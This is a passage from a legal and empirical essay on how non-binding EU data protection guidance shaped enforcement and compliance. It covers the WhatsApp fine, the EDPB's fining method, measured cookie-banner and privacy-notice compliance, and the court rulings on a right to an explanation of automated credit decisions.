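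A ban on "may" can follow from the article itself. For example, WhatsApp told users that transfers of their data outside Europe "may" rely on adequacy decisions, in which the Commission recognises that another country protects data well enough. According to Deceptive Patterns, a website that tracks manipulative design, Dixon found this insufficient. Article 13(1)(f) requires a company to state whether such a decision exists, and "may" leaves that unclear. The guidelines mattered more on the question of recipients. The article lets a company disclose either the recipients or categories of recipients, but the guidelines prefer names. Lexgo's *Data protection notices after the WhatsApp case* reports that the Irish authority agreed with the guidelines.

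WhatsApp also argued that its notice was in line with what other companies published. The law firm Fieldfisher's *Privacy notices post WhatsApp* describes the notice as typical of its time and concludes that common market practice is unlikely to sway regulators. That seems right, and it is a problem for companies, which often interpret guidance by looking at how their competitors have applied it.

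The dispute over "legitimate interests" shows most clearly what the guidelines contributed. A company may process data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh, but Article 13(1)(d) then requires it to disclose "the legitimate interests pursued". WhatsApp had listed its interests in bullet points, including one to provide "measurement, analytics, and other business services". The Irish investigator thought the list breached the article, but Dixon found in her draft that WhatsApp had complied in full.

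The German, Polish and Italian authorities objected. Poland's objection relied directly on WP260, under which a company has to describe "the specific interest". The word "specific" does not appear in Article 13(1)(d).

WhatsApp replied that its descriptions were clear and detailed, and that it had no duty to specify the third parties further or explain its business practices to users. The summary of these submissions in the EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) includes no argument about the guidelines' legal status. The EDPB did not explain why it could rely on the guidelines. It began its analysis with WP260, including the passage on the specific interest, before turning to the wording of the article and to recital 39.

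A court could, however, accept the EDPB's main reason without relying on the guidelines. Under Article 21, people have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, but they are expected to give grounds that relate to their own situation. This is hard to do unless they know which interest is the basis for each use of their data. The EDPB therefore required information for each processing operation, which goes further than naming a specific interest. It then compared WhatsApp's bullet points with the "poor practice" examples in WP260, noted the similarities, and instructed the Irish authority to reverse its finding.

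The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in McCann FitzGerald's *Key Takeaways from DPC’s Inquiry into WhatsApp’s Transparency Measures*, says that the EDPB "relied heavily" on the guidelines. They supplied the starting point and the comparison, at any rate, even if the argument from the right to object carried more of the legal weight. What is certain is that the Irish authority could no longer treat the point as advice. It had been free to interpret Article 13(1)(d) differently from the guidelines, and had done so, until the EDPB decided against it. (WhatsApp took that decision to the EU courts, where an advocate general supported its right to sue, as reported in MLex's *WhatsApp should be able to challenge EU privacy watchdogs’ decision* (2025).)

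The regulators also disagreed about anonymisation. WhatsApp collected phone numbers from its users' address books and used "lossy hashing" to convert the numbers of people who did not use WhatsApp into shortened codes. In its draft decision, the Irish regulator accepted that these codes were anonymous. After other authorities objected, the EDPB held that they were still personal data, so WhatsApp's duty to inform non-users was broader than in the draft.

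### From €50 million at most to €225 million

The Irish draft had proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* describes "a clear instruction" from the EDPB to reassess and increase the fine, but the EDPB did not name a figure. The Irish authority set the amount at €225 million.

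One reason for the increase was the EDPB's reading of Article 83(3). When a company breaches several provisions through the same or linked processing, the total fine may not exceed the amount specified for the most serious breach. The Irish authority had taken this to mean that only the most serious breach determined the fine. The EDPB read it as a limit on the total, so every breach still had to count towards the fine within that limit. Its press release, EDPB (2021), lists multiple infringements among the reasons for the recalculation.

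The EDPB also wanted the turnover of the whole Facebook group to count when calculating the legal maximum for the fine. The law firm A&L Goodbody notes in *WhatsApp inquiry considers scope of transparency obligations under the GDPR* that the EDPB wanted it to count when setting the amount of the fine as well.

The EDPB also found that WhatsApp had breached Article 13(1)(d) and the general principle of transparency in Article 5(1)(a). According to the law firm Erdem & Erdem, the EDPB reasoned that transparency is an overarching principle not limited to Articles 12 to 14, and that WhatsApp's failures were grave enough to breach the principle as well. Conformally's *Data Protection Authority of Ireland WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* puts the share of the fine for Article 5(1)(a) at €90 million.

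Without that share, the fine would still have been €135 million, well over twice the top of the Irish range. The new reading of Article 83 must therefore account for a good part of the increase. The transparency guidelines helped lengthen the list of breaches, but they do not cover how large the fine for a breach should be.

### How open criteria became a calculation

Article 83(2) of the GDPR lists eleven factors for setting a fine, such as the gravity and duration of the breach, negligence, earlier breaches and cooperation with the authority, but gives them no weights. The Working Party's October 2017 guidelines on fines discuss each factor but do not contain a formula either.

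In the Google decision, CNIL explained at length why it considered the breaches serious, mentioned the maximum of 4% of turnover, and set the fine at €50 million without showing how it calculated that figure. The Council of State held that CNIL did not have to explain it. CNIL cited turnover of about €96 billion, which put the maximum at roughly €3.84 billion, so the fine was about 1.3% of the maximum.

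The EDPB published a method in May 2022, after both decisions, and adopted the final version a year later. An authority first works out which processing operations and which breaches it is dealing with. It then chooses a starting amount according to how serious the breach is:

| Seriousness | Starting amount, as a share of the legal maximum | For a maximum of €3.84 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 10% | Up to €384 million |
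| Medium | 10 to 20% | €384 million to €768 million |
| High | 20 to 100% | €768 million or more |

The authority can reduce the starting amount steeply for smaller companies. It then adjusts for aggravating and mitigating factors, checks that the result is below the legal maximum, and considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Because the last step lets an authority depart from the calculated amount, the method narrows the range of likely fines but does not set an exact figure.

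Even so, a company that estimated its exposure from the early decisions would have greatly underestimated it under the later method, although the text of Article 83 had not changed. CNIL had called Google's breaches particularly serious, but its €50 million fine would be near the bottom of the later method's range for a breach of low seriousness.

The fining guidelines do not bind courts. The Court of Justice has not held that the *Grimaldi* duty extends to them. If the duty does extend to them, a national judge would have to consider them but could still set a different amount. The guidelines put more pressure on the authorities that adopted them, because an authority that ignores the method can expect the others to object in any cross-border case.

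A German case from before the EDPB's method shows how far a court can depart from such a calculation. In 2019 the German authorities agreed on a model that derived fines largely from turnover, and stated that it did not bind the courts. That December the federal authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre gave customer information to callers who supplied only a name and date of birth. In November 2020 the Bonn Regional Court agreed that 1&1 had broken the law, but considered the company's fault minor and objected to giving turnover so much weight. It reduced the fine to €900,000.

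## What companies did: measured compliance with consent and transparency guidance, 2018 to 2026

Few companies received a decision like Google's or WhatsApp's. To learn what the others did, computer scientists and economists collected privacy notices and cookie banners in bulk and compared them across years and countries. Their programs can detect whether a notice mentions a topic or a banner has a "reject" button, but they are less reliable for measuring whether a reader would understand the notice. They also cannot show whether a company changed its banner because of a guideline, the legal article that guideline interprets, or news of another company's fine.

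### Longer privacy notices

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) monitored the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, from January to October 2018. By the end of May, 84.5% had a privacy policy, up 4.9 percentage points from January, and 72.6% of the sites that already had one updated it around the deadline. Half of the sites made their update in May, although the GDPR had been law for two years. Between June and November, the share with a policy grew by less than one percentage point.

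The rush shows that the date mattered, but it doesn't show how much the guidance mattered. The final transparency guidelines were only weeks old, so companies would have rewritten their notices in May whether they had been waiting for the guidelines or only feared the new fines.

Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the deadline. About half the policies came from websites popular in the EU, and these grew by an average of 35% in word count. The researchers also built automated tests for seven requirements drawn from the UK regulator's published criteria, making this one of the few studies to measure notices directly against guidance. On average across the seven requirements, 15.1% of the EU policies improved and 10.3% got worse.

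The Working Party had asked above all for specific descriptions. About 25% of the EU policies became more specific, but 23% became less specific because some companies covered more of their practices by describing them more vaguely. The new notices looked slightly better. When 470 online participants rated screenshots and were told not to read the text, the share who found the EU policies attractive rose from 47.7% to 51.1%.

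German data show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. The *Mannheim Privacy Policy Panel* holds nearly 1.8 million policies that 311,539 German firms posted between 2012 and 2021. *Regulatory Compliance With Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) used a large sample of German policies and found that firms disclosed more after the GDPR, but their policies did not become more readable. The GDPR requires both disclosure and readability, but an official can quickly check whether a notice mentions retention periods, while whether it is "intelligible" is much more open to dispute.

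This study also comes closest to isolating the effect of enforcement. German firms were all subject to the same articles and EU guidelines but answered to different data protection authorities, some with much larger budgets than others. Notices were more readable where the authority had a larger budget, but the amount of disclosure was no different. Larger firms in concentrated industries also wrote more readable notices, possibly because they expected closer scrutiny. Regions with well-funded regulators may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that larger budgets made notices more readable.

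### Banners without a way to refuse

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent, as the GDPR defines it, for cookies that a website does not strictly need. Websites quickly responded with banners. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) used Degeling's data to match 3,674 sites across the 2018 crawls. The share with a banner rose from 38.9% in the last crawl before the GDPR took effect to 61.9% in the first crawl afterwards.

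Tracking hardly changed. Degeling and colleagues found 147 sites that stopped using tracking libraries and 37 that began to ask for explicit consent before using them. Some later measurements seem to show a sharp drop in trackers after May 2018, but *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) attributes the drop in one widely used archive to how the data were collected. The archive's program never clicks "accept", so it misses trackers that load only after a visitor clicks it.

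*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular UK sites that used a consent management platform, a supplier of ready-made banners. The data date from September 2019, just before the Court of Justice ruled on pre-ticked boxes. The researchers set three minimum conditions: the visitor consents by a clear action, refusing everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box is ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button at any level, and nearly a third treated actions such as scrolling or merely visiting the page as consent. More than half (56.2%) ticked optional boxes in advance, sixteen months after recital 32 began to apply.

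Other studies from those years found similar results. Matte, Bielova and Santos found at least one suspected violation on 54% of the 560 sites they reviewed, according to Nouwens and colleagues. A manual check of 300 news sites, cited in the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), found manipulative designs on 297. *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?* (2021) analysed the wording of 407 banners from March 2020. According to *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), 61% of them used vague language, which the transparency guidelines had specifically warned against.

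By 2023 researchers could click the buttons automatically. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, sent a program to 85,443 websites popular in the EU and the UK. Of the notices with an "accept" button, 56.7% had no "reject" button. Where there was one, the program clicked it and then looked at which cookies the site set. On 65.4% of those sites it still found cookies for analytics or advertising. (The program can misclassify a cookie, but in a manual check of 500 sites about nine in ten of its findings of this kind were right.)

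Bouhoula and colleagues describe "a façade of compliance" among the most popular sites, which were more likely than the least popular to show a cookie notice but also more likely to ignore a refusal. Among sites in the top 1,000 of their country that used such cookies, 24.4% had no notice, compared with 55.8% in the least popular group. Of the sites with a "reject" button, 70.1% of the top group ignored it, compared with 57.2% of the least popular group.

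The measured rate of non-compliance depends heavily on what a study counts. Matte and colleagues checked which choice the banner had recorded and found that only 5% of sites using the advertising industry's consent framework ignored a refusal. When Bouhoula's team checked the cookies themselves on sites using that framework, the figure was 81.9%. One possible explanation is that many banners correctly stored a refusal but the rest of the website did not act on it.

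### The newest counts

*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) covered 254,148 websites in 31 countries. Two thirds had a banner. Of the banners, 88% had an "accept" option on the first screen and 45% a "reject" option. Only 15% met the study's minimum conditions. This test was harder than the one behind the 11.8% figure from 2019, because it also required that "accept" and "reject" be about equally prominent and that visitors have some way to choose between purposes. The two figures therefore don't show that almost nothing had changed.

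*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same websites over time by replaying archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. On the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. Most of the growth came in two bursts, during 2022 and in 2024. The archives miss roughly half of all banners, so these percentages are approximate, but the increase is hard to doubt.

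### Was it the guidance or the fines?

France offers the best before-and-after comparison. CNIL issued a recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues found no marked rise in "reject" buttons after the recommendation or the deadline. On 31 December 2021 CNIL sanctioned Google and Facebook for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. By March 2022 about 16% more of the French sites in the study had a "reject" option, and a further 22% added one by September. In April 2022 Google announced that it would redesign its banner to follow CNIL's guidelines, and it did so across the EU.

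It seems that French website operators knew what CNIL wanted for more than a year and acted once it punished someone. The recommendation was still useful because it described what to build once they decided to act, while a fine alone would have left them guessing about the design. These conclusions call for caution because one of the study's five authors works at CNIL, and "reject" buttons also spread in other countries in 2022.

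Complaints from campaigners also had an effect. In May 2021 the association None Of Your Business wrote to the owners of 500 websites that used OneTrust, a large consent management platform, before filing formal complaints, which could lead regulators to fine them. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems it had raised.

Comparisons between countries are much harder to interpret. The last column of the table comes from Nouwens and colleagues' 2025 survey, and the other figures come from Dimova and colleagues.

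| Country | Cookie cases | Total fines | First guidance | Banners with a "reject" option, September 2024 | Banners meeting minimum conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None listed | 2020 | 60.6% | 17% |
| Spain | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019 | 43.2% | 28% |
| Slovakia | None listed | None listed | None listed | 42.7% | 25% |
| France | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 | 42.0% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 14 | €1.2 million | 2019 | 25.8% | 9% |
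| Greece | 4 | €0.4 million | 2020 | 20.7% | 13% |
| Slovenia | None listed | None listed | None listed | 17.7% | 3% |

Across 23 countries, Dimova's team found that "reject" options were more common where the regulator had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62) and where it had brought more cases (0.42). Every country with ten or more cases also had guidance, so the higher correlation for guidance doesn't establish that it matters more than enforcement. The study counts Austria and Belgium as having guidance, although they published it only in 2023. The fines are also a noisy measure, because the researchers found cases by searching summaries for the word "cookie". Ireland's total, for example, is €225 million, exactly the amount of the WhatsApp fine, which concerned privacy notices.

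In 2025, Nouwens and colleagues used a regression instead and got a different result. Guidance was associated with a compliance rate 2.8 points higher, while a national history of fines had no measurable effect. They warn that this doesn't prove fines fail, because no complete list of fines exists and the size and timing of a fine probably matter.

Comparisons of this sort can also understate what a fine achieved. If a French fine leads Google to change its banner in all member states, and other websites follow, compliance also rises in countries whose regulators did nothing. Slovakia may be an example, since it has no listed guidance or cases but has one of the better compliance records in both studies. Slovenia also has no listed guidance or cases, but it is near the bottom.

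*Trends in Privacy Dialog Design after the GDPR* (2023), an earlier study that followed banners on 911 American and European news sites for 18 months, also found more ways to refuse and fewer nudges. It attributes some of this to outside interventions, but these include both guidance and compliance tools from governments and third parties. On present evidence, guidance alone probably has a small effect, and guidance backed by a well-publicised sanction a much larger one. The evidence for the larger effect, which comes from the French data, is stronger than any study's evidence for the smaller one.

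### Why companies follow text that does not bind them

Compliance with guidance depends heavily on how much a company loses by following it. Adding paragraphs to a privacy notice takes some of a lawyer's time, and hardly any customers leave because of them. A company loses much more by adding a "reject" button, because fewer visitors consent. In an experiment with 40 people in the United States, Nouwens and colleagues inserted artificial banners into ordinary browsing and found that removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but three other experiments listed in the 2025 survey found increases of 13 to 30 points. This would explain why companies rewrote their notices within weeks but took years to let visitors refuse.

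Avoiding a dispute is one reason to follow the guidelines. WhatsApp's dispute has gone on for years, and few firms would spend that long defending the word "may" in a privacy notice, even if they thought the guidelines went too far. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator again has more to lose, because a dispute over one notice can make the next inspection more difficult. The German finding that industries with a history of regulatory scrutiny wrote more readable notices fits this explanation, although the researchers measured notices and did not ask firms for their reasons.

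Advisers add their own caution because a lawyer who recommends ignoring a guideline will be blamed if a fine follows, while nobody is likely to notice overly strict advice. Many website owners, however, get their practical advice from the company that supplies their cookie banner. Dimova and colleagues cite interviews by Kusk and Nouwens with European website owners, many of whom did not know which technologies ran on their own pages and relied on automated cookie scans to comply. Some suppliers also sell "consent optimization", which involves testing banner designs to find the one that gets the most people to accept.

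In the 2025 survey, the choice of banner supplier accounted for 17.8% of the variation in compliance, compared with 0.8% for guidance. Banners from the shopping platform Shopify met the minimum conditions 65% of the time, compared with 8% for those from CookieYes, the second most common supplier. Dimova's team nevertheless credits website owners with most of the improvement, because "reject" buttons spread at a similar pace on sites with no outside supplier. Both findings can be true if a website's initial compliance depends on its supplier's defaults and any later improvement depends on pressure on the owner.

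A fuller account of motives comes from the United States. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people from federal agencies, industry and campaign groups. He found the pressure to follow guidance strongest where a company needs an agency's approval in advance or is under its continuous supervision. Where an agency can only punish afterwards, companies weigh the chance of getting caught and the cost of the proceedings. He also noted the influence of compliance officers, whose profession inclines them to stay close to the agency's wishes. American agencies work under different law, so his findings offer only a comparison. Still, the publisher of an ordinary website needs no approval and may never hear from its regulator, so Parrillo's account suggests that guidance would be weakest there.

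### The case that guidance mostly produces paperwork

Nouwens and colleagues suggest that fifteen years of argument over banner design may have created "surface-level consent theatre" while the tracking continued. They argue that regulators and researchers have tried to perfect a form of consent for an activity that EU law, properly applied, would largely prohibit.

The evidence for this view is strong on both privacy notices and tracking. Notices became longer and, on the German evidence, no easier to read. Many sites in Bouhoula's test ignored a refusal, so their "reject" buttons were of very little use to visitors.

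The argument is weaker against guidance in particular, because the long list of disclosures comes from the GDPR itself, and the guidelines had asked for brevity and plain words. Companies did the part that was easy to do and easy to verify. Some "reject" buttons also appear to work. On roughly a third of the sites that had one, Bouhoula's program found no sign of tracking cookies after clicking it.

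Regulators can see that a button is missing by opening the page, but they have to press a button and then examine the cookies on each site to check that the button works.

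## The right to an explanation: from a recital to a court judgment, 2012 to 2025

The cookie banner studies measured compliance with a duty that binding law plainly contains. It was much less clear whether a company had any duty to explain a decision that software made about someone, such as refusing a loan. Lawyers argued about this for nearly nine years because the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only once, in the non-binding recital 71.

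### How the explanation ended up in the preamble

The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. The Parliament's civil liberties committee added one in a November 2013 report by Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green member (summarised in the European Parliament's *Personal data protection*, 2013). *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) traces what happened to it. Under the Parliament's version of the article, which would have been binding, a human had to assess the case whenever profiling had serious effects on somebody, and the person affected was to receive "an explanation of the decision reached after such an assessment".

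The Council's draft of December 2014 kept three safeguards in the article (human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision) and moved the explanation to the accompanying recital. The final text did the same, and the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2016) records that members approved it without amendment on 14 April 2016. The negotiators did replace "such as", which had introduced the Council's list of safeguards, with "at least", a change that mattered later.

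| Text | Binding? | What it offers the person | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 71 | No | "Specific information", human intervention, a chance to express a view and challenge the decision, and "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" | Whenever the GDPR allows an automated decision |
| Article 22(3) | Yes | "At least" human intervention and a chance to express a view and contest the decision | When the decision is necessary for a contract or rests on explicit consent |
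| Article 15(1)(h) | Yes | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing | When the person asks for access |

All three deal with decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Articles 13 and 14 repeat the wording of Article 15(1)(h) but require the company to provide the information without waiting for a request.

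The move made the recital's wording less clear. In the Parliament's draft, "such an assessment" meant a human assessment. The recital mentions human "intervention" instead, so it is no longer obvious which assessment "such assessment" refers to. Read strictly, the recital might provide for an explanation only after a person has reviewed the case. The Court of Justice later interpreted it to mean an explanation of the automated decision itself.

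### Does the right exist?

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that one could tell, for example, whether minority applicants are less likely to get a loan because they belong to a minority.

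Goodman and Flaxman's short legal argument changed over time. According to Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, the first version relied on recital 71, while a later one derived the right from Articles 13 and 14. The first version fails under *Casa* because a recital cannot itself constitute a rule. The later version avoids that problem, but Article 13 requires a company to provide information when it collects the data, and Goodman and Flaxman do not say how this information could explain a decision the company has not yet made.

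In their reply, Wachter and colleagues distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision, and noted that only the first can be given before a decision is made. Article 15 lets a person ask after the decision, but it uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They concluded that the GDPR grants a limited "right to be informed" about the system.

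On recital 71, they quoted *Casa* and argued that the recital had nothing to clarify because the minimum requirements in Article 22(3) were unambiguous. The drafting history suggested to them that the legislature had deliberately left the explanation out of the article. They also considered it unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that nobody had clearly laid down. But they accepted that a court might one day read an explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires.

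They were right that the recital alone could not create the right. Their claim that Article 22(3) is unambiguous is weaker. "At least" makes the three safeguards a minimum, and "suitable" is very open-ended. A court could count an explanation among the suitable measures without clearly contradicting the article's wording, and so stay within the limit set in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*. The drafting history is a better objection, since the Parliament had asked for a right to an explanation and had not got it. But in *Sturgeon* the Court had relied partly on a recital to find a right to compensation that no article mentioned.

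Wachter and colleagues also used recital 71 to read Article 15(1)(h) narrowly. They argued that if the drafters had wanted the article to cover individual decisions, it would be odd for them to word it differently from the recital. This is a legitimate use of a recital, but it depends on careful drafting, and the stray "such assessment" is a reason to doubt that the drafting was careful.

Selbst and Powles found the right to an explanation in the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is probably not a programmer. Selbst and Powles proposed judging it by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, it should help her understand the decision well enough to exercise her rights, for instance to contest it under Article 22(3) or to work out whether she has a discrimination claim. Recital 71 supports this reading,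 but the right does not depend on the recital.

Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the model, together with a person's data, also explains her result. That is correct in principle, but a complete account of a complicated model may be of no use to a loan applicant. Selbst and Powles acknowledged that many systems could not yet be explained at either level. They wrote that if the law required something a technology could not provide, companies would have to do without the technology.

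Their position fits the case law on recitals best of the three, because a binding article supplies the right and the recital only has to help interpret it. The vagueness of "meaningful" and "logic" gives a court a reason to consult the recital. But earlier practice counted against their position, since the 1995 directive had already given people access to "the logic involved", and Wachter and colleagues reported that member states had mostly limited this to general information about the system.

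Many careful readers thought the texts were too muddled to settle whether an explanation was required. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale called them a "strange mishmash" that could not firmly be said to require one in all circumstances, or even in any.

### What the Working Party told companies to do

Companies had to act before the academics agreed. The Article 29 Working Party adopted guidelines on automated decisions, known as WP251, in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018.

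In WP251, the Working Party also read Article 22 as a prohibition on automated decisions. Under this reading, a lender needs one of the permitted grounds before it automates refusals: a contract that makes the decision necessary, a law that authorises it or the customer's explicit consent. The reading was disputed because the article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could also mean that a lender may automate every refusal until a customer objects. Recital 71 supports the Working Party's reading because it lists the cases in which automated decisions "should be allowed", which suggests that they are otherwise prohibited.

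A company could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. According to the October 2017 draft, which Selbst and Powles quote, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Under WP251, companies should find simple ways to tell people the reasoning behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it. They did not necessarily have to disclose the algorithm, but they had to give enough information for people to understand the reasons for the decision, and complexity was "no excuse" for withholding it. The guidelines suggested describing the factors in the decision and their weight "on an aggregate level". The draft also listed details that companies would usually need to give, such as the categories of data, where the data came from and why the profile was relevant.

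The "reasons for the decision" are close to what recital 71 describes, but the Working Party based them on the binding words "meaningful information". It also recommended checks that customers would not see. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) contrasts the access right in Article 15(1)(h), which serves individuals, with WP251's recommendation of "algorithmic auditing", in which experts test whether a system works as intended and does not discriminate.

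### SCHUFA: when a credit score is a decision

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the first case on Article 22 to reach the Court of Justice came from Germany. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA added that its clients made the actual decisions.

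If that was right, Article 22 left a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ any information about the logic behind the score, because it had made no decision, and the lender generally could not provide that information, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The Court closed this gap in *Case C-634/21* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. It also read Article 22(1) as a "prohibition in principle", as the Working Party had done, but it cited its advocate general for this, not WP251.

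Recital 71 appears at several points in the reasoning, with varying weight:

- In paragraph 45 it confirms that "decision" is a broad term, since the recital mentions measures and gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. The Court had already inferred a broad meaning from the article's wording.
- In paragraph 53 the Court reads it together with Article 22(2) to conclude that automated decisions are lawful only in the listed cases. The article is enough for that.
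- Paragraphs 58 and 59 use it to describe the risks of profiling, including discrimination.
- In paragraph 66 it does much more. Article 22(2)(b) requires a national law that authorises automated decisions to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. "In the light of recital 71", the Court held, those measures must include appropriate statistical procedures and steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

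The recital uses "should" where the Court wrote "must", and Article 22 does not mention statistical procedures. The Court's reading is compatible with *Casa* because Article 22 imposes the duty to take suitable measures, but most of the content of that duty came from the recital.

The same paragraph then lists the rights people must have: human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to challenge the decision. It leaves out an explanation, although recital 71 mentions one in the same sentence as the other three. The Court may simply have been following Article 22(3), and nobody had asked it about explanations. Still, after *SCHUFA* a company could fairly argue that the Court had used recital 71 extensively without finding a right to an explanation in it.

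### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that the information was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h). The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. Neither explained why she had been refused a cheap phone contract.

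That ruling became final, but CK still received no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already provided enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to decide what the company had to tell her. It appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose comparable scores for other people so that she could check this information. The court referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice in 2022.

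In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The words "actually applied" matter in CK's case because the information she received did not match the outcome. If the company had produced a different profile for the phone operator, it had to explain how it arrived at that one.

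The Court's judgment largely rejects Wachter and colleagues' narrow reading of Article 15(1)(h), because a general description of a scoring system would not tell CK how it produced her result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court announced a person's right to know how the decision "was taken in respect of him or her".

The Court did not, however, accept the expert's list as the standard. It held that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, as Article 12(1) requires. The Court cited page 25 of WP251 in support. A company therefore cannot comply by sending a customer its source code, or refuse to explain because the code is complicated.

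In his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) would have gone further than the Court in one respect. He wanted the information to describe the criteria and their weighting, and to be complete enough for CK to verify it. The Court required that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, but it did not expressly require the weighting. It pointed CK to the general right of access in Article 15(1) for checking whether the data were correct.

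### Explaining a refusal by changing the data

The Court also said that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

A hypothetical phone company requires a score of 60. Every applicant starts with 30 points and gets 3 for each year at their current address (up to five years), 10 for a bank account older than three years, and 20 for no missed payments in the past twelve months. An applicant with one year at her address, a bank account older than three years and a missed payment eight months ago scores 30 + 3 + 10 = 43.

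| Her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 43 | Refused |
| The same, without the missed payment | 63 | Accepted |
| The same, but with five years at her address | 55 | Refused |

Without disclosing its formula, the company could write to her, "We refused your application because of a missed payment eight months ago. Without it, we would have accepted you. Living longer at your address would not have been enough." If the payment was never late, she knows which record to correct and on what ground to contest the refusal. If it was late, she knows that applying again in five months should work.

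Companies can abuse this method by choosing which change to mention. Suppose everybody starts with 50 points and the company deducts 20 for living in her postcode. Her score is still 43, and a different postcode would also have raised it to 63. If the company mentioned only the missed payment, its letter would be true but would hide the more troubling reason. The Court requires that people understand which of their data went into the decision, and this should force the company to mention the postcode. But the letter might still not reveal that a different postcode alone would have won her the contract.

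### Who decides what is a trade secret

Both credit agencies had refused to say more, citing trade secrets. Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet because it generally excluded access that would endanger a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that considers information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

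The Court relied on Article 23, which requires restrictions on access to be necessary and proportionate, and on recital 63, which mentions trade secrets but adds that they should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts, because companies do not have to disclose the algorithm and a plain explanation rarely reveals a trade secret.

### How much the recital contributed

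The Court turns to Recital 71 late in its reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. By paragraph 50 it had already concluded, from the wording and context of Article 15(1)(h), that the provision covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles behind a result. In paragraphs 55 and 56 it adds the argument from purpose that Selbst and Powles had made in 2017: people cannot effectively contest a decision under Article 22(3) if they do not understand the reasons for it.

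The Court turns to the recital only in paragraph 57, saying it is "apparent" from it that a person "must have the right to obtain an explanation of that decision", although the recital uses "should". The next sentence concludes that Article 15(1)(h) "therefore" grants a right to an explanation. The earlier paragraphs support the same result without the recital, but read alone, these two sentences seem to let a recital create a right, which *Casa* forbids. Richard de la Tour had argued in the opposite order, deriving the right from the article and then merely noting that recital 71 was consistent with it. The judgment's formal ruling mentions only the article.

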